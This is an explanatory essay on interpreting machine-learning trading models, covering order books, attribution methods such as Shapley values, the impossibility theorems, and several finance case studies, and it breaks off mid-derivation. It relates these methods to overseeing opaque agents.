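# Interpreting machine-learning trading models, and what they teach about overseeing opaque agents

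## How trading models work and what it means to explain one

A machine-learning trading model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from past market data. Engineers choose a general form for the program, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs fit the data. Trading firms use these models to forecast prices, set the prices they quote to clients and break large orders into small ones. The models often work well, but nobody wrote down the rules they follow, and a trader can learn almost nothing from reading the weights.

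Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained model does and why. Trading is a demanding setting for this work because firms have money at stake, exchanges keep detailed records, regulators can ask why a firm sent an order, and other traders react to what the model does. People who oversee other opaque agents, meaning systems that pursue an objective using a learned procedure their overseers cannot read, face much the same problem.

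### From data to an order

A trading model usually supplies one number to a longer chain of software rather than trading by itself. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is a standards body that firms in the wholesale markets set up for themselves. Its *AI in Trading* (2026) illustrates such a chain with a currency dealer that continuously offers to buy and sell. Suppose this dealer has just bought €20 million from clients and wants to hold about €5 million.

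The chain starts with market prices, the dealer's own holdings, news reports and central bank statements. A language model condenses the text into a score for market mood. Language models are slow by trading standards, so the dealer keeps this one several steps away from any order. A statistical model then combines the mood score with price data to forecast, say, that the euro will fall slightly over the next few minutes.

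Other models turn the forecast into a position size. A risk model compares the €20 million with what the dealer is willing to hold, and a market-impact model estimates how far the dealer's own selling would push the price down. The result might be a target of selling €15 million over ten minutes. An execution algorithm then determines where, when and in what pieces to sell. It may also adjust the prices the dealer quotes to make clients more likely to buy euros. In FMSB's case, this stage uses reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to earn more reward.

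Every order must pass a pre-trade control before it leaves the firm. This automatic check is separate from the trading model and compares the order with fixed limits on price, size and position. If an earlier fault turned a €150,000 order into a €150 million one, the control would block it, whatever had caused the error.

According to FMSB, firms most often use AI in small modules that supply inputs to conventional software, such as forecasts of price, volume or liquidity. In one of its examples, an algorithm aims to match the day's volume-weighted average price. A learned model predicts the volume, and ordinary rules alone split and schedule the order. Less often, AI takes over part of the system's logic, such as choosing the trading venue.

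Explaining a forecast therefore does not explain an order. The dealer above might have sold €15 million even if the forecast had pointed the other way, because it held too much. Anyone asking why the firm sold at four minutes past ten needs to know the holdings, the limits and the impact estimate as well as the forecast. A related problem, which the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) describes in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), is that the audit trail can lose detail in more places when there are several data feeds and several layers of models.

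### How widely firms use such models

Estimates of how much trading uses machine learning vary widely, mostly because definitions differ. In 2022, the AFM examined four large high-frequency firms that trade with their own money, according to the regulator's summary, *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* reports that 80% to 100% of these firms' algorithms for trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component.

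The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, seemed to find the opposite in its 2025 survey. Of the 836 uses of AI it collected, 10 were algorithmic trading and 3 were high-frequency trading. But ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) covers a very different population. Nearly two-thirds of the 728 respondents had fewer than 50 staff, and only eight were Dutch. The wording of the questions probably matters too. The AFM noticed that a firm may deny using machine learning in its trading, yet agree that a machine-learning model sets the price or volatility figure its trading algorithm depends on.

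Autonomous agents are much rarer than learned forecasts. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which 105 financial firms answered in full. Of those firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, or planned to within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). St. Clair's (2026) article is headlined *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*.

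At the Dutch firms, ordinary code cancels or amends orders many times a second as learned forecasts change, and no person approves each one. Whether AI "decided" those trades depends partly on what one means by the word. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, as of 2026, few firms use one learned system for the whole chain from data to order.

### The limit order book

Much of the data these models learn from comes from the limit order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell a security at each price. A small order book might look like this.

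| Price | Shares wanted (bids) | Shares for sale (asks) |
|---|---|---|
| $100.03 | | 600 |
| $100.02 | | 400 |
| $100.01 | | 200 |
| $99.99 | 300 | |
| $99.98 | 500 | |
| $99.97 | 400 | |

The best bid is $99.99, the best ask is $100.01, and their midpoint is $100.00. A trader can change this book in three basic ways. A limit order specifies a price and a quantity, and waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order trades at once at the best available prices. A cancellation removes an order that is still waiting.

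Now someone sends a market order to buy 500 shares. It takes all 200 shares at $100.01 and then 300 of the 400 at $100.02, for an average of $100.016. The sellers at $100.02 sell in the order they arrived. The best ask is now $100.02, so the purchase has raised the midpoint by half a cent, to $100.005.

Orders that never trade can also affect a model's forecasts. Before the purchase, the book held 1,200 shares on each side. Adding a bid for 1,200 shares at $99.97 would have made the buying side twice as large as the selling side without any shares changing hands. Forecasting models commonly use the imbalance between the two sides as an input, so a trader can shift their forecasts by placing an order they intend to cancel, which is known as spoofing. The AFM worries that such effects may go unnoticed for longer in machine-learning systems, where the same imbalance may enter a model in ten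 combinations with other inputs.

### Forecasters, simulators and agents

Three sorts of model can learn from this data, and an explanation of one may be of little use for another.

A forecaster outputs a prediction, such as the midpoint one second from now, and people write the rule that turns it into an action. The AFM gives an example in a few lines of code that send a buy order if the model predicts a higher price. Even when the prediction is complicated, the possible actions are few and anyone can read them.

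A market simulator generates plausible next orders. *Representation Learning of Limit Order Book* (Zhong, Lin and Yang, 2025) treats the next state of the book as a function of the current book, the orders that arrive and the exchange's matching rules. Because the matching rules are public, a simulator only has to learn which orders arrive. It can then run an artificial market indefinitely by feeding its own output back in. Researchers can use simulators to test trading strategies without risking money, though a strategy that does well there may be exploiting a flaw in the simulator.

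An agent chooses actions. In the AFM's example, a dealer lets a trained agent pick the price level for its next order, and the agent picks the fifth-best level because that choice contributed most to past profitable runs. The programmer specified the possible actions but does not know in advance which one the agent will take. The AFM found no reinforcement learning of this type in use at the firms it examined in 2022. Several Dutch firms expected the technique to spread, and the currency dealer in FMSB's illustrative case does use it for execution. However, an illustrative case is weak evidence of how common the technique has become.

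The natural question about a forecaster is what drives its predictions. With an agent, we also want to know what it will do to earn its reward, including things no one thought to forbid.

All three sorts of model usually contain learned representations, the patterns of internal numbers that a trained model uses to encode its inputs. For example, 100 successive snapshots of an order book with ten price levels on each side contain 100 × 10 × 4 = 4,000 numbers, because each level has a bid price, a bid volume, an ask price and an ask volume. A model might compress these into 64 numbers and compute its forecast from those. Zhong and colleagues write this as a function *F* that maps the book data *S* to a short list *R* = *F*(*S*), and a second function that maps *R* to the answer. Training selects whatever *R* helps with the task. The 64 numbers have no labels, and a familiar quantity such as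 volatility may be spread across many of them.

### Four kinds of explanation

**Feature attribution** methods find which inputs mattered by dividing a model's output among them and giving each a score. If a model forecasts a rise of 0.3 cents, the method might credit 0.2 to imbalance, 0.15 to the recent price trend and −0.05 to volatility. The Shapley value, a popular score, is the average amount an input adds to the output across all possible orders of revealing the inputs. Attribution can show that imbalance mattered, but not what the model computed from it.

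**Probing** tests what information a model encodes internally. A researcher records the model's internal numbers *h* as it processes many inputs, picks a quantity such as volatility, and trains a simple model, often just a weighted sum *w·h* + *b*, to predict that quantity from *h*. If the probe succeeds on new data, *h* contains the information. Even an untrained network preserves much of the information in its input, so the result needs a comparison. *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model* (2026) therefore compares its probes for order-flow imbalance, a measure of buying against selling pressure, with probes of a network of the same architecture with random weights.

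A probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to get round this. It is a second network that rewrites *h* as a much longer list of features *f*, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds *h* from that list. Its training typically minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|,

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt version. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises having many features active at once, with λ setting the balance. People then examine the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and try to give it a name, such as "falling prices". The name is a guess, which may fit the top examples and fail on the rest.

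A model can contain information that does not affect its output. **Steering** tests whether the model uses that information. The researcher replaces the model's internal numbers *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a chosen direction and α sets the size of the push, and checks whether the output changes as expected. If *v* is thought to represent buying pressure, a push along *v* should raise the price forecast, and a push the other way should lower it. If the forecast does not change, the model may encode buying pressure without using it. A large push can put the model into an internal state that no real market would produce, so the result may be poor evidence of how the model normally behaves.

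A **behavioural test** shows what the model does when conditions change, without requiring access to its internals. The tester might add the fake 1,200-share bid to the book above and see whether the forecast rises, or put a trading agent into a simulated crash. This gives direct evidence of behaviour, but only under the conditions someone tried. A model that behaves well in fifty simulated crashes may do so for a reason that doesn't hold in the next one, which is why knowing something about the mechanism would help.

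### Why markets are hard on explanations

The signals are weak. Researchers often measure a forecast by its out-of-sample R², the share of variation it explains in data not used for training. Suppose a well-calibrated forecast of price changes has an R² of 1%. Its correlation with the outcome is then 0.1, and if both follow normal distributions, it gets the direction right about 53% of the time. That can be profitable over enough trades, but it takes roughly a thousand independent forecasts to distinguish such a record from coin-flipping with reasonable confidence. A model that forecasts every second can produce that many quickly, while a single monthly forecast would take more than 80 years. A model trained on such data will have fitted some noise, and a perfectly accurate attribution will reflect that noise as well as the signal.

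Overlap between inputs is a subtler problem. The AFM found models with hundreds or thousands of inputs, many of them variations on one idea, such as order book imbalance over the last microsecond, the last ten and the last twenty. Suppose two such inputs, *a* and *b*, are nearly always equal. A model that computes 2*a* and a model that computes *a* + *b* will then make nearly the same forecasts on past data. Attribution gives all the credit to *a* in the first model and splits it evenly between *a* and *b* in the second. Both results are correct, but the difference matters if a burst of orders moves *a* and not *b*, because the first model will then react twice as strongly as the second.

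Relationships also change over time. Firms retrain their models regularly, so an explanation of last month's weights may not hold for this month's. AFM warns that a self-learning algorithm can drift even when its code is unchanged, because the data change, the market enters a new regime, or the market responds to the algorithm itself. Some of the noise in order books is also deliberate. Zhong and colleagues point out that frequent cancellations reflect other traders' strategies, which makes them unlike ordinary measurement error.

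Perhaps the most awkward feature is that the market responds to the model's own trades. FMSB describes a hypothetical bond-trading agent that treats short-term price moves as signals, some of which its own orders caused. In the small order book above, such an agent buys 500 shares and the midpoint rises half a cent. The agent treats the rise as an upward trend and buys again, which pushes the price up further. An attribution method would correctly attribute the purchases to the recent price trend, but the same explanation would be true of a harmless trend-following model. Replaying recorded prices would not expose the fault either, because recorded prices do not move when the agent buys. Exposing it would require a simulator in which prices respond to the agent's orders.

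### A standard for understanding

These difficulties suggest that, as a working standard, an explanation should predict behaviour in conditions not yet seen. "The model follows imbalance" is a start, but a tester can check a more specific prediction, preferably written down beforehand, such as "If a 1,200-share bid appears at $99.97 and nothing else changes, the forecast will rise by about 0.1 cents." The conditions must also be new in a relevant way. Fresh data from the same quiet month is a mild test, and data in which *a* and *b* diverge is a much better one. The explanation should also predict better than the simple assumption that the model will keep behaving as it did before.

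A compliance officer may only want to know whether a model relies on a data feed that the firm has no right to use. The answer still implies a forecast, because if the model relies on the feed, scrambling the feed should change its output. Many modest explanations meet the standard in this way within a limited range, and an overseer can use them as long as someone has stated that range.

A more serious worry is that the standard is too lax. A second opaque network trained to imitate the first might predict its behaviour very well while leaving everyone as ignorant as before. So a person must be able to work out the prediction from the explanation, without just running another model. Firms can reply that they can monitor a model and cap its orders without understanding it, and FMSB tends to favour this approach for complex models. These controls are a reasonable way to contain damage, but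 they don't tell an overseer what the model will do next. The AFM argues that when an algorithm seems to have caused disorderly trading, the firm needs to explain the algorithm's behaviour so that others can judge whether the trading was legitimate.

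## Scoring the inputs of a stock-return network

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018; final version in the Review of Financial Studies, 2020) compared thirteen models that forecast each US-listed stock's return over the next month. Its machine learning is now dated, since the best network has only about 30,000 weights. The study is still a convenient case for feature attribution because the inputs have familiar names, the researchers ranked them in two ways, and later work has made it clearer which parts of such a ranking to trust.

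### The data and the forecasts

The data cover nearly 30,000 stocks from March 1957 to December 2016. Each stock has 94 characteristics, such as the company's size, its recent returns and how heavily people trade its shares. The researchers also multiplied every characteristic by each of eight economy-wide figures, such as the Treasury-bill rate, so that a model could learn that size matters more in some economic conditions than in others. Adding 74 industry indicators gives 94 × (8 + 1) + 74 = 920 inputs.

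The best network passes these inputs through three layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The forecast is a weighted sum of the last layer's eight outputs. Training starts from random weights, so two copies of the same network can produce different forecasts. Gu and colleagues therefore trained several copies and averaged their forecasts.

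They first fitted the models on 1957–1974 and used 1975–1986 to choose settings. They then tested the forecasts on 1987–2016, refitting once a year. Their out-of-sample R² is

R² = 1 − Σ(*r* − *r̂*)² / Σ*r*²,

where *r* is a stock's return above the Treasury-bill rate, *r̂* is the forecast, and the sums run over every stock and month in the test period. A model that always forecasts zero scores 0.

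| Model | Monthly out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, all inputs | −3.46% |
| Ordinary regression, three inputs | 0.16% |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.33% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.33% |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.40% |
| Neural network, five hidden layers | 0.36% |

An ordinary regression with all the inputs fitted so much noise that forecasting zero for every stock would have been more accurate. If the benchmark were each stock's historical average return instead of zero, every model's R² would have been about three percentage points higher, because the historical average is a very poor forecast.

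An R² of 0.40% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 between forecast and outcome, but the forecasts were still useful. Gu and colleagues simulated a strategy that bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold the tenth with the lowest, weighting the stocks by market value. Its annual Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility, was 1.35 with the network's forecasts and 0.61 with the three-input regression's. The network also helped time the S&P 500, raising the Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to 0.77, although researchers have since disagreed about market timing with much larger models.

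### What the ranking showed

To measure an input's importance, Gu and colleagues set it to zero for every stock, kept the rest of the model fixed and recorded how far R² fell. They had already converted each characteristic to a rank between −1 and 1, so zero represented the median stock. With company size, for example, the fall in R² measures how much worse the model would fit if every company had the median size.

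Price trends ranked highest, making up five of the top seven characteristics across all the models. They were led by short-term reversal, the tendency of last month's winners to do worse this month. Measures of liquidity and risk came next, followed by valuation ratios and other accounting figures. Finance researchers had known about most of these patterns for years. The network's advantage over a regression seems to have come from combining the characteristics in more complicated ways, since a model that allowed curved effects but no interactions did little better than the linear models.

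Two checks lend this ranking some support. A second measure of importance, based on how steeply the forecast changes with each input, produced scores that were 84% to 98% correlated with the originals, depending on the model. The researchers also added five made-up characteristics that had no connection to returns, and these ranked near the bottom. This check is particularly helpful because they measured the fall in R² on training data, where an input could look important merely because it helped the model fit noise.

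The ranking doesn't show whether a high value of an input raises or lowers the forecast. To find out, Gu and colleagues varied one input at a time while holding the others at their medians. In the three-layer network, moving a company from median size down to the 20th percentile raised its forecast return by about 2.4 percentage points a year. Moving its volatility from the median up to the 80th percentile lowered the forecast by about 3 points. The effect of one input could also depend on another. Among small stocks, the forecast fell roughly in a straight line as last month's return rose, while among large stocks it fell mainly after a month of gains. The resulting curves come much closer than the ranking to predicting how the network will behave in new conditions, at least for companies near the median on the other inputs.

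The models also disagreed about the eight economy-wide figures. The default spread, the extra yield on riskier corporate bonds, received 24% of the importance among these figures in the random forest and 0.06% in the three-layer network. The study found no significant difference in accuracy between the two models. An analyst who trained only one of them would have judged credit conditions important or negligible depending on which one they chose.

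### Two signals that always agree

Overlapping inputs are one likely reason for such results, as with the order book imbalance signals discussed earlier. How an attribution method handles the overlap matters too, and a small example using the Shapley value shows why. For input *i*, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*C*) ].

Here *n* is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set *C* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*C*) is the model's expected output when we know only the inputs in *C*. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *C* come before *i*. The second is the change in expected output when we learn *i* after already knowing *C*.

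Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the formula with a parliament in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties have a majority and none has one alone, so each gets a third of the credit for passing a vote. Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions:

- The scores add up to the difference between the output with all inputs known and the output with none known.
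- If one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- Inputs that always make the same contribution get the same score.
- An input that never changes anything gets zero.

A trading model needs all its inputs to produce an output, but the formula doesn't specify what to substitute for missing ones, so someone has to choose.

Suppose two signals have always been equal in past data, where each averaged zero, and both are now 2. Model A outputs the first signal and Model B outputs the mean of the two, so both models output 2.

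One option is to replace a missing signal with a draw from its past values, ignoring the other signal. For these models, that gives the same result as replacing it with its average of zero. The other option is to use the correlation between the signals. If one signal is 2, the missing one must be 2 as well.

| Model and method | Neither known | Only first known | Only second known | Both known | Scores |
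|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, independent | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| B, independent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| A or B, respecting correlation | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |

With two inputs, a signal's score is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. For model A with independent replacement, the first signal scores ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2 and the second scores ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.

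If the first signal stays at 2 and the second drops to −2, model A still outputs 2, while model B outputs 0.

The independent scores show this difference in advance. Both models are plain weighted sums, so a score of 2 on a signal of 2 implies a weight of 1, and we can work out the new outputs from the weights. But computing these scores requires running the models on a pair of values, 2 and 0, that never occurred in the past. Training does little to determine how a large network behaves on such pairs, so its scores may depend heavily on accidents of fitting. The independent scores also don't show that the second signal would have served model A just as well as the first.

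The correlation-respecting scores rely only on pairs that occurred. They show that either signal is enough to know the output, which is useful to a researcher who wants to know what information predicts returns, but they do not show the difference between models A and B. They would also mislead a compliance officer checking that model A does not use the second signal's data feed, because they give that feed half the credit. For an overseer worried about unusual conditions, the independent scores are more useful despite their faults.

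Gu and colleagues set one input to the median and left the others alone. This is a form of independent replacement, and it can also miss inputs the model uses. For example, if a model outputs whichever of the two signals is further from zero, setting either one to zero changes nothing as long as the other is intact, so both would look useless.

### The impossibility theorems

Models A and B are linear, so their scores determine how the output responds to each signal. Neural networks are much less constrained. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2024) proves that, for such models, a large family of attribution methods can do no better than guessing how the output responds.

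The family consists of methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus a baseline output, and linear if its scores for a sum of models are the sums of its scores for each model. These are the first two of the four Shapley conditions. The family includes SHAP, a popular software package that approximates Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which moves the inputs gradually from the baseline to their current values and adds up the model's slopes along the way.

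Two networks that each take one signal show how the problem arises. The signal's baseline is 0 and its current value is 2. Network P outputs the signal itself. Network Q's output rises from 0 to 3 as the signal goes from 0 to 1, then falls to 2 as the signal reaches 2. Any complete method gives the signal a score of 2 in both networks, yet a small further rise in the signal would raise P's output and lower Q's.

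The same construction works with many inputs. The difference between Q and P is a bump that equals zero at both the baseline and the current value but slopes steeply downwards at the current value. If we add this bump to a large network, the new scores are the old scores plus the bump's scores, by linearity, and the bump's scores sum to zero, by completeness. Under SHAP or Integrated Gradients, every input's score stays the same, but the network's response to a small change in the signal may have reversed.

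Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem therefore requires a class of possible models rich enough to contain such bumps, which neural networks easily provide. The question must also concern something the scores leave free to vary, such as how the model responds near its current inputs. Suppose a tester uses the scores to identify networks whose forecasts would rise with a signal. In the worst case, the percentage of these networks that the tester identifies plus the percentage of other networks that the tester correctly rules out is at most 100%, a total that a coin flip also achieves.

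This result limits what the scores guarantee, though a particular trained network may still be well behaved. A firm can also avoid the problem by restricting its models, for instance to ones in which a higher signal can never lower the forecast. But a tester who knows only that the model is a neural network and that momentum scored 2 can't infer how the forecast would change if momentum rose a little.

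When the question is specific, a simple remedy is to raise momentum a little and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues, who also ran tests on eight datasets, concluded that such repeated runs can outperform more elaborate attribution methods. The stock-return network's curves, which vary one input at a time, are an early example of this approach.

### Disagreement between methods and between retrained models

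Even complete and linear methods can give different scores to the same inputs. Suppose a model outputs *x*₁² × *x*₂, both inputs are 1, and the baseline for both is 0. If either input is missing, the output is 0, so Shapley values split the credit equally, ½ each. Integrated Gradients gives ⅔ to *x*₁ and ⅓ to *x*₂, because as both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the model's slope in *x*₁ is always twice its slope in *x*₂. Both calculations are correct, and each pair of scores adds up to 1.

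*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, traces such differences to a few choices, including what it means for an input to be missing, what to compare the output with, and which path to follow between the two. Two methods can therefore disagree without either having failed. An analyst who reports a score without stating these choices leaves out part of what it means.

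Some disagreement is sampling error. With many inputs, the software can't try every set *C*, so it tries a random selection, and a second run may give a different ranking. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* offers tests of whether the top few places would stay the same with more sampling. The tests don't help with instability from retraining the model.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study this kind of instability in *The Attribution Impossibility*. They prove that when inputs overlap strongly, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every input. If two inputs carry much the same information, training can produce one good model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking must change between these models, so a ranking that stays fixed must be wrong about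 one of them, unless it gives up completeness by declaring a tie.

Caraker and colleagues found this instability in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. In their example, the top factor in a credit model switches between a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio when the lender retrains the model with a new random seed, which is awkward where the law requires a lender to give reasons. Some types of model make the problem worse. In their idealised account of boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of those before it, whichever of two correlated inputs happens to be chosen first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as the other, where ρ is their correlation. When ρ is 0.9, that is more than five times as much.

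The proposed remedy is to retrain the model at least 25 times and average the scores, which brings reversals below 1% and leaves interchangeable inputs roughly tied. The average describes the collection of models, so it may be wrong about the single model a firm uses.

In light of these results, the 2020 ranking's finding that price trends matter more than most accounting figures is probably sound, since it compares groups of inputs, appears in many kinds of model and comes from averaged networks. Gu and colleagues also found that the top third of the ranking barely changed over 30 yearly refits, although successive refits shared most of their data. The order of two closely related momentum measures within the price-trend group is much less reliable.

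### Catching errors and leaks

Practitioners can reply that they rarely need such precise scores. They often want to find out whether something has gone badly wrong with the data, and a rough ranking may be enough for that.

A leak is information in the training data that would not have been available at the time of the forecast. Gu and colleagues guarded against leaks by delaying quarterly accounts by at least four months and annual accounts by at least six. Suppose an engineer building a similar model forgets the delay. In early January the model receives companies' profits for the quarter that has just ended, weeks before investors see them. Its R² rises to an implausible 3%, and return on assets moves from the middle of the published ranking to first place. The engineer looks up when companies published those figures, restores the delay and retrains the model. A fall in R² back to 0.4%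 would confirm the leak.

The impossibility theorems matter little for this use, because the engineer uses the score only to decide which of 94 columns to check first, not to infer how the model responds to small changes in profits. A false alarm wastes an hour of work. A ranking in which nothing looks suspicious is weaker evidence, because the same missing delay would affect dozens of overlapping accounting figures, and the leaked information might be spread so thinly among them that none stands out.

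### Scoring the inputs of an agent

Researchers can apply the same methods to an agent by treating its action as the output. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents* (Fathi and Hientzsch, 2023) does this with an agent that hedges a call option, a contract giving its owner the right to buy a stock at a fixed price. A trader can offset most of the option's risk with a certain number of shares, called delta, which a standard formula gives. Delta changes whenever the stock price moves, so following it exactly requires constant trading. A good hedger should therefore tolerate some mismatch when trades are costly.

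The agent's five inputs were the time, the stock price, the option price, delta and the number of shares it held. It trained on 5,000 simulated runs, each covering the 30-day life of an option. For a profit of *P* over one step, it incurred a penalty of −*P* + (λ/2)*P*², which favours profit but discourages large swings in either direction.

SHAP ranked delta as the most important input when trading was free, and the current holding rose to second place when trading was expensive. Fathi and Hientzsch inferred that the agent had learned a no-transaction band, a range of mismatches within which it doesn't trade. They then plotted its trades, and the agent often seemed to leave small mismatches alone. Halfway through the option's life, the standard deviation of its daily trades was 9.4, against 12.4 for a strategy that followed delta exactly.

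The inference is plausible, but the scores can't establish it. Suppose the delta strategy would hold 50 shares and the agent holds 46. An agent with a no-trade band of five shares does nothing, while one that always closes half the gap buys two. Both agents' decisions depend on the current holding, so that input would score highly for either agent, and both trade less than the delta strategy. The plots are better evidence, although Fathi and Hientzsch list a trading-cost setting of 0.1 for the SHAP comparison and 0.01 for the plots. A more direct test would vary the holding one share at a time, with everything else fixed, and look for a range of holdings in which the agent doesn't trade.

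Overlapping inputs make these scores harder to interpret too. In this simulation, the stock price and the time determine the option price exactly. Fathi and Hientzsch trained a second agent by a different method and withheld delta from it. Without trading costs, its most important input was the option price, and with costs it was the stock price. The change may reflect a new strategy, or the agent may just have learned to use the other of two nearly interchangeable inputs. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that earlier researchers who applied the SHAP package to agents implicitly assumed independent inputs, because the package had no other option. For a hedging agent, this would mean scoring its reaction to option prices that could not occur at the given stock price and time.

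A further difficulty is deciding what the scores should explain. In their 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. Each requires a different *v*(*C*) in the Shapley formula, as Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, set out:

- For behaviour, *v*(*C*) is the probability of a given action, averaged over the situations that match the known inputs.
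- For outcomes, it is the reward the agent would actually earn if it had to act in the current situation knowing only those inputs.
- For predictions, it is the estimated reward, averaged over the matching situations.

An input's scores for behaviour, outcomes and prediction can differ completely. In an example from the 2023 paper, a driver reaches a junction where the left and right routes are equally short. The driver turns left on seeing a road sign and right otherwise, so the sign gets a large score for behaviour and zero for outcomes. In another example, an agent on a small grid should always go north, and it can expect a reward of 8 from the far row and 9 from the near one. Learning that it is in the far row lowers the predicted reward from 8.5 to 8, so the row gets a prediction score of −0.5. The row's scores for behaviour and outcomes are zero because the agent goes north from either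 row.

The hedging scores describe behaviour. They suggest that the current holding influences the agent's trades, but they don't measure how much this saves in trading costs. The kind of score an overseer needs depends on the task. Someone investigating why an agent sent an order to one exchange rather than another wants to explain behaviour, even if prices on the two exchanges were identical. A risk manager deciding which data feeds need a backup should care more about outcomes.

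Outcome scores are also the hardest to compute. An exact Shapley calculation covers every subset of the inputs: 32 subsets for the hedging agent's five inputs and about 2 × 10²⁸ for 94 stock characteristics. For outcome scores, each subset also requires estimating what the agent would earn if it acted on less information. Beechey and Şimşek train neural networks to approximate these quantities, which makes the calculation feasible but adds another source of error. Outcome scores also depend on the simulator. Fathi and Hientzsch assumed that the agent's trades don't move prices, so scores from their simulator would leave out any profit or loss the agent causes by moving the market.

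## What a market-timing model with 12,000 features had learned

Attribution scores could not show what the stock-return network computed from its inputs. Economists have used algebra to work this out almost completely for another forecasting model, but they still disagree about what the answer means. That model, from *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022; published in the Journal of Finance in 2024), forecasts next month's return on the whole US stock market and sets the size of an investment accordingly. Kelly and colleagues fitted up to 12,000 coefficients to as little as 12 months of data.

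### Twelve thousand features from fifteen predictors

The inputs are 15 monthly series covering 1926 to 2020, including inflation, the Treasury-bill rate, the dividend yield and last month's market return. Economists had tried most of them for decades with little success.

Kelly and colleagues expanded these predictors into random features, which are randomly chosen transformations of the inputs. To make a pair of features, they drew 15 random numbers, used them as weights in a sum of the predictors, doubled the sum, and took its sine and cosine. Repeating this 6,000 times gives 12,000 features. Training chooses one coefficient for each feature and leaves the random numbers unchanged. The forecast is the sum of the features, weighted by these coefficients.

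With 12,000 coefficients and 12 returns, countless sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Ridge regression chooses among them by minimising

(average squared error) + *z* Σ*b*²,

where the *b*'s are the coefficients and *z* is a penalty on large ones. When *z* is almost zero, the method picks the perfect fit with the smallest Σ*b*². A larger *z* gives smaller coefficients and a looser fit. Each month, the researchers refitted the model to the latest 12 months and took a position in the market proportional to the forecast. They repeated the exercise with 1,000 sets of random numbers and averaged the results.

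With 12,000 features and *z* = 1,000, the strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.47 and a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.6%. An almost unpenalised linear regression on the same 15 predictors had a Sharpe ratio of −0.11 and an R² of −9,764%.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* that simply holding the market would have earned a Sharpe ratio of 0.51 between 1931 and 2020. The case for the model therefore rests on its gains having come at different times from the market's. Its information ratio was 0.31, with a t-statistic of 2.9 (researchers usually want at least 2). This ratio is the average return that market exposure doesn't explain, divided by the volatility of that unexplained return. The strategy also cut its position before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period, and Kelly and colleagues wrote that it had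 learned to do this.

Kelly and colleagues also offered a theory of why more features should help. Nobody knows the true relationship between the predictors and returns, and a larger model can approximate it more closely. Overfitting is worst when there are about as many features as months, because there is then only one perfect fit and its coefficients can be enormous. With many more features than months, the method can choose a perfect fit with small coefficients, so the forecasts become less erratic. They proved that, with the best choice of penalty, the expected R² and Sharpe ratio rise steadily as the model grows. The proof assumes that the numbers of months and features grow together without limit, and that the included features are only weakly related to the omitted ones. It gives a reason to expect some benefit from complexity, but it doesn't show that a model could learn much from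 12 months.

### The forecast as a weighted sum of past returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that this model learned almost nothing from its 12 months. His argument starts from the formula for the smallest perfect fit. Let *Z* be a table with 12 rows, one for each month in the window, and 12,000 columns, one for each feature. Let *r* be the list of the 12 returns that followed, and *z*ₜ the list of today's features. The coefficients are

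*b* = *Z*′(*ZZ*′)⁻¹*r*,

where the prime swaps a table's rows and columns. Multiplying by *Z* gives *Zb* = *r*, so the fit is indeed perfect. The forecast is then

*z*ₜ′*b* = [*z*ₜ′*Z*′(*ZZ*′)⁻¹]*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*r*₁₂.

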